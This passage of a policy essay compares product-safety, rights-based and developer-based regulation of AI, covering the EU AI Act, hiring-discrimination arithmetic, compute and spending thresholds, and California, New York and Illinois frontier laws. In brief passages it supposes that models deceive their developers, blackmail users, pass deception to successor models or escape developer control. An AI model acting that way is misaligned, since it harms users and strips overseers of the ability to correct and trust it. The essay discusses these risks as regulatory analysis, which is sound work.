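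A third habit is to present political choices as technical ones, which the law professor Wendy Wagner has called the "science charade". US regulators once had to decide how much of a possible carcinogen to allow in food, but had only animal studies. They converted the results to humans using a factor of 100, which looked scientific but was largely a judgement about how cautious to be.

Fairness in hiring raises a similar choice. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for nursing jobs, and 60 of the women and 40 of the men are qualified. A perfectly accurate tool would select those 100 people, so it would select men at two thirds of the rate for women. If the developer adjusted the tool to select 50 of each, it would reject ten qualified women and accept ten unqualified men. A developer might have a good reason to prefer either version, especially if men had less opportunity to qualify. Testing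 cannot settle which version is fair, but a standards committee or an engineer may decide it as a detail of the software.

Kaminski's last criticism is that risk regulation seldom compensates anyone. Kaminski and Selbst think this matters even more in Europe because, they say, the EU has no harmonised product liability law. That claim overlooks the directive on defective products, though the directive wouldn't help someone whose only complaint is discrimination.

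### What other laws add

Defenders of the Act can reply that it was never supposed to be the only law protecting rights. Kaminski and Selbst accept that this partly justifies the product safety approach. Equality law still forbids discrimination, and the GDPR lets people see their data, complain to an authority and sue for compensation. The GDPR also restricts important decisions that a company makes entirely by computer. Where it allows them, it usually gives the person a right to contest the result and have a human review it.

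A case about the German credit agency SCHUFA shows how rights law can cover a situation its drafters didn't spell out. SCHUFA calculated people's credit scores and passed them to lenders, and it argued that only the lenders made decisions. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that the score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. One person's complaint therefore changed the legal position of everyone such an agency scores. No product test would have produced that answer, because the software ran correctly.

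Someone who believes a company has broken the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, but the Act gives her no right to sue the authority or the company. The GDPR lets people sue both, and the national court can refer difficult questions to the Court of Justice. With fewer cases under the AI Act, courts will probably issue fewer rulings on how it protects rights.

The Act's drafters added two protections after Europe's data protection regulators complained that the first version ignored the people affected by AI. One is a right to an explanation. If a hospital rejects a nurse on the basis of a CV-ranking tool, she can ask what part the tool played and what the main reasons for the decision were. If the answer suggests that the tool ranked her lower because of a career break to raise children, she can start to build a sex discrimination case. Under European equality law, once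 she has shown facts that suggest discrimination, the hospital must prove that there was none. The limits of this right to an explanation aren't clear yet. A court in Sofia has asked the Court of Justice whether the right covers a customer who wants to know how a phone company's software calculated her bill.

The other addition is the fundamental rights impact assessment. Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance must complete one before first using a high-risk system. They must describe who is likely to be affected, how those people could be harmed, and what the organisation will do if they are, including how they can complain. They then send the results to the market surveillance authority. This answers part of Kaminski and Selbst's objection, because the assessment covers the benefits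 office as well as its software.

How much the assessments achieve will depend on how seriously organisations take them. Ződi predicts that many will copy a template, as he says they often do with data protection assessments. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) describes the lack of a method for assessing risks to rights as the Act's "elephant in the room". According to a University of Oxford law blog post (2025), enforcement runs through standards and market surveillance, and no authority exists to tell an organisation simply not to use a system. These predictions can't be tested yet because the main duties for listed high-risk uses don't apply yet.

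Tech Policy Press' *Europe is looking to water down AI protections. It should reinforce them* argues that explanations and complaints are a necessary start but leave people with few remedies. The nurse can use equality law only if she suspects discrimination, asks for an explanation and can afford a lawyer. Most rejected applicants won't do any of this, which is the best reason to check the tool before sale as well.

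### Three tools that pass and a process that fails

Even a perfect check of every product can miss discrimination that arises when an employer uses several products together. A common rule of thumb comes from guidelines that US government agencies adopted in 1978. If a hiring process selects one group at less than four fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate, this is a sign of possible discrimination.

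Suppose an employer uses three AI tools in sequence, each from a different company. The first ranks CVs, the second marks an online test and the third scores a video interview. Each tool lets through 50% of the candidates from group A who reach it and 41% of those from group B. Group B's rate is 82% of group A's, so every tool passes the four-fifths test. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Group A still in | Group B still in | Group B's overall rate compared with group A's |
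|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| After the CV tool | 5,000 | 4,100 | 82% |
| After the online test | 2,500 | 1,681 | 67% |
| After the video interview | 1,250 | 689 | 55% |

The rates multiply:

0.82 × 0.82 × 0.82 ≈ 0.55

All three developers could honestly report that their tools had passed, yet someone from group B has little more than half the chance that someone from group A has. For the whole process to pass, each tool would need a ratio of about 93%. A developer can't easily plan for this, because it doesn't know how many other tools its customers use.

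The result also depends on how the tools overlap, which nobody can find out by testing them separately. The table assumes that each tool puts the remaining members of group B at the same disadvantage. But if all three marked people down for career gaps, the CV tool might reject most people who had them at the start. The later tools would then have fewer gaps to penalise, and the overall ratio could stay close to 82%.

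The employer can easily find out by counting how many people from each group applied and how many got through. The totals at the bottom of the table, 689 and 1,250, would show the problem. The American guidelines call for checking the whole process first, then its parts if the total suggests discrimination. So the example is a good argument against relying only on product checks, but it doesn't show that the harm is impossible to check. The AI Act leaves a gap here because it doesn't require most private employers to carry out a rights impact assessment, although equality law still applies to their decisions.

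Checking only the total would also be a mistake. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the US Supreme Court considered a written promotion exam that Black candidates passed at 68% of the white candidates' rate. The state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones. The Court held that the people who had failed the exam could still sue, because the law protects individuals and a good overall result does not help someone excluded by an unfair test.

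Some harms are easier to see in the product than in any employer's figures. Suppose a well-qualified man applies to ten employers, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting him. If the employers use unrelated methods, the chance that all ten reject him is 0.2 to the power of ten, or about one in ten million. If they all use the same tool and it gives him the same result every time, the chance is 20%. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so none of them would notice a difference. The tool's developer is much better placed to notice, which favours product checks.

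### Harms that no single product causes

Nobody is in that employer's position when the harm is spread across a whole society. Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, gives the example of smartphones and teenagers' mental health. Some researchers blame phones and social media for a decline, though others dispute it. If they are right, the harm came from millions of children getting phones, the way several companies designed their feeds, and the fact that everyone's friends were online too, rather than from the first iPhone or any one app. A regulator who reviewed each phone and app before release would have found nothing serious enough to justify blocking it. Leicht expects the same problem with AI companions, therapists and advisers, whose effects depend on how many people use them and what those people stop doing as a result.

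*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on emotional reliance on chatbots. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to different kinds of conversation. In every version, people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Voice seemed to help at first compared with text, but its advantage shrank among heavy users.

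This supports Leicht only moderately. The researchers didn't assign how much people used the chatbot beyond a daily minimum, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way round. They also didn't include a group without a chatbot. The trial does show that a company can test one product for emotional effects and compare designs, which is more than Leicht's argument might suggest. But it can't show how people who don't use chatbots are affected when many of their friends start confiding in one.

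Mengesha and colleagues' estimates of how chatbots respond to users in crisis illustrate the problem better. The share of those conversations that included a bad response fell from 2024 to 2025, but the total number of bad responses rose because many more people were using chatbots. Product safety rules mostly act on the share, which a product inspector could rightly take as a sign of a safer product, even though a public health official could rightly see a growing problem in the total.

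Leicht claims that stricter product regulation would have done nothing about phones. This is true of checks on each product before release, but governments have other rules for products that cause harm through widespread use. They set minimum ages for buying alcohol, restrict tobacco advertising and tax both. In December 2025, Australia similarly began requiring the main social media platforms to keep out children under 16. A rule like this covers a whole category, so nobody has to prove which app did the damage. But lawmakers have to notice the harm first, and by then many people may depend on the product.

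Antibiotics go through one of the strictest product checks. Regulators can test whether a new antibiotic cures an infection and what side effects it has. Resistance is harder to address at that stage because it grows with the total amount that doctors prescribe and farmers use, over many years and across many brands. Health authorities therefore monitor resistance nationally and limit unnecessary prescriptions, in addition to testing each drug. A similar combination could work for AI companions.

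### Weighing benefits in one field against harms in another

Leicht also thinks product rules leave out too many of AI's benefits. A model's general knowledge and skill at explaining make it a good tutor, but they could also make it useful to a criminal, and a developer can't easily remove one use and keep the other. If officials look only at crime, they may restrict the model without considering the pupils who would have learned from it.

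Leicht expects politics to make this worse. Campaigners against scams will want rules about scams, biosecurity experts about pathogens, and unions about jobs. Each demand may be reasonable, but nobody speaks for the benefits that all the rules together would prevent. He predicts that the accumulated rules will eventually provoke a backlash that removes useful protections along with the rest. The 2026 delay to the AI Act fits this prediction only loosely, because much of the delay is due to missing standards and most of the duties survive. The changes also didn't satisfy critics who consider the Act too demanding. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls them more cosmetic than real.

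AI's benefits also seem to have advocates. AI companies lobby hard, and the AI Act's official aims include promoting the uptake of AI as well as protecting health, safety and rights. Product liability takes more account of benefits than Leicht suggests when he says that a company gets no credit in court for the people its system has helped. Under the American risk-utility test, a jury considers what users would lose from a safer design, although a company can't offset an injury to one person with unrelated help to another.

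Medicines approval comes closer to the kind of weighing Leicht wants, because regulators accept serious side effects from a drug that does enough good. Usually the same patients receive the benefits and bear the risks, but regulators can also consider harm to other people. In 2017 the FDA asked the maker of the painkiller Opana ER to withdraw it because it had decided that the drug's benefits no longer outweighed its risks. The drug worked for patients who took it as prescribed, but others were misusing it by injecting it, which had contributed to outbreaks of HIV and hepatitis C. A product regulator can therefore weigh one group's gain against another's loss, at least when both come from a drug with a few known uses.

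Cost-benefit analysis is a more general method, and American agencies already use it for rules on pollution and road safety. Suppose a model's tutoring is worth $5 billion a year. The model also gives criminals a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that would cost $10 trillion:

expected harm = 1/10,000 × $10 trillion = $1 billion

On these invented figures, releasing the model is worth $4 billion a year. But if the chance is one in 1,000, the expected harm is $10 billion and the release is a bad idea. Nobody can reliably tell those two probabilities apart, so the method makes the trade-off explicit without settling it. Leicht is right that ordinary product checks don't offer such a comparison. He prefers rules on what goes into AI, including the companies and the computing power, and accepts that some preventable scams, job losses and crimes would follow.

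Leicht wants regulators to make more trade-offs like this, but rights lawyers want some of them ruled out. Kaminski warns that when officials add up costs and benefits for a whole society, a small gain for millions can outweigh even an immense harm to one person. Lawmakers could reasonably agree with Leicht about a tutoring model that makes scams slightly easier and with the rights lawyers about the pregnant nurse, since no saving in recruitment costs would make it lawful to reject her.

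## The case for regulating the developer instead of the product

Leicht would rather regulate what goes into AI, including the companies that build it, than check each product. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (July 2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball, who had proposed private certification a few months earlier, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan describe what rules for the companies might look like. They argue that rules on the most dangerous AI should cover the large developers at the frontier, of which they count five to ten in the United States. Under this approach, which they call entity-based regulation, the rules would apply to a company because of what it is and does, not because of one model or use.

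They are thinking of models that deceive their developers, carry out large cyberattacks or help someone make a biological weapon. They don't propose regulating developers this way for narrow programs, such as those that process insurance claims, and they expect some rules on models and uses to remain. Ball later joined a White House science office and now works at OpenAI, which a law of this kind would cover.

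### The burden of rules on use

Their main example of a use-based law is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write a risk management plan and an impact assessment for any system whose decisions could materially affect someone's access to jobs, loans, health care and similar things. At least a dozen other states had bills with the same basic framework.

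This may be reasonable for a bank that lets software decide on loans. But the bill also counted the smaller choices that lead up to a final decision. A supermarket chain that advertises a vacancy on social media relies on an algorithm to choose who sees the advert, so it might have needed both documents before posting it. It might even have needed them before asking a chatbot for help with the job description.

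Better drafting could remove the oddest cases. It would be harder to reduce the number of people affected, because a handful of companies develop frontier models and a huge number of organisations use them. If 200,000 companies each used a chatbot for five covered tasks, they would have to write a million assessments, mostly about the same few models. Many would struggle to answer technical questions that even AI researchers find difficult. Some would give up on AI, and others would let only senior managers decide how to use it. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be a serious loss, because the economic benefits of a general-purpose technology come largely from many people trying it in their own work.

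Rules on use also apply too late to prevent some dangers. If a model learns during training to deceive people, every customer gets a deceptive model, and few could detect the problem. Making users responsible for preventing harm would make little sense when the danger is that the model might blackmail them.

### Why a computing threshold misses capable models

Other lawmakers have tried to regulate the models themselves, using the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model as a sign of how dangerous it might be. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Supporters chose that number to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. No research showed that models become dangerous at that point.

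In September 2024, the month Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to train it to reason before answering, and it did better when it had more time to think. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, has since reported a similar effect in AI agents, which can solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power during the task. A threshold based on training does not account for gains from computing power used after training, or for a company that runs a hundred small models together.

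The operations are also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise questions such as these:

- If one model writes practice material for another, does that work count towards the second model's total?
- If a training run crashes and the company restarts it from a saved copy, does it count the lost work?
- If a model keeps learning after release, does all its later work count as training?
- If a model above the line invents a more efficient design, and the company uses that design to train a new model below the line, does the law cover the new model?

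Legislators could answer all of these questions, but each state might answer them differently, and companies would have a reason to keep their models just below the threshold.

A fixed threshold can also come to cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for its strictest duties on general-purpose models. A small agency that had to monitor 300 models would have less time for the few most capable ones.

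Updating the number helps less than one might expect, because lawmakers want it to do two things. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year (an invented rate). A model that takes 10^26 operations today would then take the following amounts over the next three years:

10^26 → 3.3 × 10^25 → 1.1 × 10^25 → 3.7 × 10^24

Lawmakers can't use a single threshold for training compute both to keep covering models with a given ability and to cover only the leading models. The first goal would require lowering the threshold every year. The second would require raising it, because the computing used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data.

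Ball and Ramakrishnan object to laws that try to measure danger directly, arguing that experts still disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to test for them. A company would also have a reason not to look for a dangerous ability if finding one brought it under the law.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested pretraining loss as another measure for voluntary limits. It shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in using it to set a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it wouldn't capture much of what made o1 better than earlier models.

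### A trigger based on spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would start with how much a company spends. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators could choose another amount, count only spending on computing, or combine the two. A start-up would know it was exempt, and a regulator could list the covered companies without understanding how models are trained.

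A large developer might try to split its research among subsidiaries, each below $1 billion. Bank regulators and courts already deal with this trick by treating companies under common control as one. The split would also be hard to hide, because few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier.

Advocates of regulating the developer compare AI with finance and insurance, where many American rules depend on a company's size or other characteristics. A drugmaker's actions don't usually make a pill more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a bank that stops checking its borrowers can quickly turn a safe product into a risky one. Frontier AI developers seem closer to banks, because they keep running and changing their models after customers start to rely on them. Attackers also keep finding new ways around the models' safeguards.

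The comparison with banking is weaker on measurement. A bank supervisor can check how much capital a bank holds against possible losses, but nobody has an equivalent figure for AI. Even good figures don't guarantee good supervision. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had noticed problems but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough.

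### What product law doesn't reach

Rules for AI developers could cover dangers that a check on a finished product would miss because they are not defects in the product. For example, a foreign government might steal a training method and use it to build its own powerful model. An employee might sabotage the systems that monitor a developer's AI agents, or managers might quietly abolish the committee that reviews safety decisions.

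A law that regulates developers could also cover models that a company uses but doesn't sell. A developer might use a model to trade on financial markets or to train its successor. If the model doing the training were deceptive, it could make its successor deceptive too before any customer saw either of them. Testing models separately could also miss dangers that arise when they are used together. For example, one model might be a very capable agent with no special knowledge of pathogens, while a weaker one could supply that knowledge.

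Product law depends on knowing when a maker has produced something new, but AI companies adjust and combine their models all the time. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a company report at regular intervals on major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its models, so that nobody has to decide whether an update counts as a new model. The company would also report between those dates if it made a decision likely to increase the danger substantially.

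They don't say how strict the rules should be. At one end, companies would only have to publish information about their riskiest work. At the other, inspectors would watch them as closely as they watch nuclear power stations. In between, a law might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board.

### What the 2026 evidence says about both triggers

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training. Our World in Data gives an estimate of about 9.4 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. So models from two leading companies can fall on opposite sides of the 10^26 line, partly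 because one company trains more efficiently.

According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish saw a lesson for lawmakers in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. He said the incident fell outside the rules because they relied only on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

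The disclosure strongly supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection to judging each model by the computation used to train it, but it is weaker evidence against using computation to decide which companies to regulate. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply to backslashN that "most" means Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the threshold. If even one is, a law covering every developer that has trained such a model would cover Anthropic. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a rule like this a sensible intermediate step. However, outsiders would struggle to check which developers it covered, because about half of notable models have no figure for training computation, including many of the newest leading ones.

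David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, opposes the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. He argues that this is about a hundredth of the compute leading models use, so the rules would burden smaller developers and help rich ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He had already warned that an Anthropic draft bill with this threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Adding a spending or revenue test to the lower threshold would address much of this objection.

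A spending threshold would also go out of date. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). A $1 billion threshold might have missed Anthropic in 2023, depending on its other research costs and its plans. At the same rate of growth, a start-up that spends $65 million a year would cross the threshold in two years. That may be the right time to start supervising it, but lawmakers would have to revisit the amount. They would also have to define research spending, since companies use the same chips to train models and to serve customers.

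### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, partly follows the company-based approach. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the law's thresholds as based on both the developer and the model. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties if it and its affiliates also had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

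California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks and decides whether to release a model. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased models, internal governance, and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must follow this framework and must normally send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use every three months. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report on the model and summarise its risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers must publish a shorter report.

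New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to match California's law more closely, replacing a computing test for large developers with California's $500 million revenue test and cutting the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The table compares the two laws, using the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* for New York and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* for California's penalties.

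| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
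| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |

New York has gone further towards supervision. Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the state's new office can make rules. The office is part of the department that oversees the state's banks and insurers. To develop or run a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a statement naming its owners and whom the office can contact. Large developers also share the cost of running the scheme.

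Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to another Morrison Foerster note, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). California legislators had considered requiring audits from 2030 but dropped the requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

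SB 53's computing threshold leaves a gap even for companies the law clearly covers. Developers must publish reports on new frontier models and report critical incidents involving them. But if a large developer's agent runs on a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the law only encourages the developer to report an incident. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can check. Outsiders can check a developer's revenue much more easily than the computing used to train its models.

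### Thresholds of harm in frontier laws

These laws regulate the developer, but they still define the harm they are meant to prevent. SB 1047 would have required developers to plan for "critical harms" and take reasonable care to avoid them. It defined these as certain outcomes that caused mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sought damages from developers that failed to comply.

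SB 53 and the RAISE Act define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Neither law counts a fall in share prices as property damage. Anthropic's draft federal bill has a similar threshold, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

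Regulating developers keeps the harms-based framing but changes which harms count and how early the duties begin. A company's computing and revenue determine whether the duties apply, but the company must still estimate in its risk assessments how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. The words "single incident" exclude harms that build up over many incidents. If a chatbot's design contributed to the deaths of 60 users in 60 separate conversations, the total would probably not meet the definition, even though it exceeds the threshold of 50.

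### Supervisors and resident evaluators

The comparison with finance has led to proposals for a new supervisor. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes how a similar body might work for AI. Google and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, support the idea, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reported in July to have helped draft a plan for one.

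American frontier developers would have to join the body. Its examiners would audit how developers select data, train models and monitor them after release. Models would have to pass safety tests even if only the developer's own staff used them. Companies that disputed a finding could appeal, eventually to a federal court. Thomas thinks a private body could write rules faster than a government agency and pay engineers about $1 million a year, which Congress is unlikely to allow for civil servants.

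The obvious danger is that the companies would control their own regulator. To prevent this, Thomas would give independent governors two or three more seats than industry, much as FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. A government supervisor would approve every rule and could write its own if the regulator failed to act. A charge on providers of computing power would fund the regulator, so that no single developer could threaten to withhold money. The plan needs legislation to work fully, and a determined user could still download a foreign model. Thomas would start with a membership threshold of 10^26 operations, which the supervisor would later replace with a test of capability.

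A voluntary form of close supervision has already begun. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced a plan to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. In October the company gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) compares these evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

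A bank examiner has legal powers that these evaluators lack. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require what it calls narrow redactions. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help competitors, which is plausible, since the assessment was about how much AI was speeding up its research. METR could at least disclose the redactions and list much of what was missing. But readers have to trust METR's judgement on the main points, and no law obliges either company to keep letting evaluators in. A government examiner could see the same secrets without publishing them and could also order changes.

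### Small developers, weak promises and captured supervisors

A small company might build a model as dangerous as a large company's. SB 53's preamble acknowledges that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation. Anthropic's disclosure makes this more pressing, because the less computing a frontier model needs, the more companies can afford to build one. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the leading developers will still create the newest dangers, so society needs to watch them in any case. They admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and they doubt that strict controls on owning models would work for long without international cooperation.

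Companies may also publish procedures without becoming safer. SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify that a company follows its framework, according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The state has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law may even reward modest promises, because a company that carries out nine of ten promised tests has broken its framework, while one that promises five and carries them all out has complied. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends SB 53 as a first step that gives lawmakers evidence for better rules, but agrees that California needs stronger outside assessment. The audits in Illinois should help to show whether companies keep their promises, but not necessarily whether those promises were good enough.

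Supervisors may also come to see things as the companies do. There are few experts, and they change jobs often. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI, and one the California office that receives incident reports. Developers also help write the rules. Anthropic shared its draft bill with several congressional offices. Sacks thought the bill reached too far, while Mowshowitz (2026), who wants stronger safeguards, considered it an unacceptable compromise in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. A company's support for a law is a good reason to have someone other than the developers set the thresholds, as Thomas proposes, but it doesn't prove that the law serves the company. By McCandlish's account, the lower computing threshold would burden Anthropic more than most.

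Most everyday injuries would remain outside these laws. The company in Ghent that ranks nurses' CVs spends far less than $1 billion on research, and rejecting a nurse unfairly isn't a catastrophe in the legal sense. Even if the tool ran on a large developer's model, the hospital's instructions and the way its staff used the rankings could still cause the discrimination. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some uses may need new laws, and point out that others, such as identity fraud, are already illegal.

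## Whether a system with no single purpose can be assessed as a product

The company in Ghent could build its next CV-ranking tool on a general-purpose model that it rents from a large developer. The company knows what to test because the tool has one purpose, but the developer doesn't know whether customers will use its model to rank nurses, explain algebra or plan a chemistry experiment. Supporters of product-style rules think the law can divide the duties between the two companies. Critics reply that safety under product law depends on a product's purpose, and the model has no particular purpose.

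### Why product law needs a purpose

*Unveiling Hidden Assumptions* (Boine, 2025), a doctoral thesis on EU AI law, gives the example of geotextiles, synthetic fabrics that reinforce or drain the ground. Geotextiles sold for roads must meet a different European standard from those sold for dams, so nobody can say which tests a fabric has to pass without knowing where it will be used.

The AI Act also assesses a system against its intended purpose. It defines performance as the system's ability "to achieve its intended purpose". The purpose also helps determine whether the system is high-risk, how accurate it must be and which tests it needs. Testing doesn't have to go beyond what the purpose requires.

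Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that product assessment suits narrow systems. The developer of a program that predicts loan defaults can keep some past loans out of the training data, run the program on them and compare its predictions with whether the borrowers defaulted. It is clear what to measure, and the test covers the kind of cases the program will meet. Someone else can repeat the test and get the same result.

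Developers first train language models to predict missing words in an enormous amount of text, which is not a task that users need done. Testers therefore use benchmarks, sets of questions meant to measure general abilities such as reasoning. Wang and colleagues point out that benchmark scores are often poor predictors of how well a model does a particular job. A model can also behave very differently after a customer gives it new instructions or trains it further (fine-tuning).

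People also find uses that the developer never planned. Boine notes that OpenAI didn't set out to teach GPT-4 chess, but the model could play it, though badly. Researchers have used another language model to reproduce the scores of COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate how likely defendants were to reoffend. A developer listing its model's likely uses at release could easily have missed this use.

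### One model in three products

Suppose an American developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, and three European companies pay for access to it. One in Dublin builds a tutoring app, one in Ghent builds a CV tool, and one in Lyon builds an assistant that suggests ways to make industrial chemicals. Under the AI Act the American developer is the provider of the model, and each European company is the provider of its own system.

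The CV tool is high-risk. The tutoring app is high-risk if it evaluates pupils' learning for a school, but probably not if it only explains algebra to a child at home. The chemistry assistant isn't on the high-risk list, although its misuse could do the most damage of the three.

| | Tutoring app | CV-ranking tool | Chemistry assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk? | If it evaluates pupils for a school | Yes | No |
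| What its provider can test | Whether its marks match those of good teachers | Whether equally qualified men and women get similar ranks | Whether its methods work and it refuses obvious requests for poisons |
| A fault its provider can fix | It follows the wrong syllabus | Its instructions penalise career breaks | It has no filter for banned substances |
| A fault that needs the model's developer | It tends to agree with wrong answers | It learned prejudices from its training text | It has detailed knowledge of nerve agents |

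The Ghent company can run the most convincing test, because its task is narrow even though the model is general. It can change one detail in a CV, such as the applicant's sex, and see whether the rank changes. If it does, the company can rewrite its instructions or fine-tune the model, but it can't search the original training data for the cause. It also has to repeat the test whenever the developer replaces the model with a new version.

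The Dublin company can test its app's marking but can't list everything a lonely 14-year-old might bring up. Suppose the app tells pupils that their wrong answers are right, because the developer's training rewarded agreeable replies. The company may notice first because it has the conversations, but only the developer can retrain the model and is likely to learn that an app for nurses has the same fault. Similarly, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) argues that every system built on a model inherits its dangerous capabilities, but that nobody can see them by looking at a single application.

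The Lyon company is in the weakest position because its staff know about solvents, not chemical weapons, and a proper test would need specialists and perhaps secret information.

A clear purpose wouldn't have removed this danger, however. Boine describes how researchers took a program for discovering drugs and reversed the setting that steered it away from toxic molecules. In six hours it suggested 40,000 possible chemical weapons. That program was a narrow tool with an obvious purpose, so narrow and general systems differ partly in degree. But a toxicologist could have predicted that misuse, whereas nobody can list every possible misuse of a model that also tutors children and ranks nurses.

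### The EU's separate rules for models

The European Commission set out its purpose-based approach in February 2020, four months before OpenAI released GPT-3, and kept it in the 2021 proposal for the AI Act. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) says its popularity surprised EU legislators. The legislators were already negotiating the Act and added duties for general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025.

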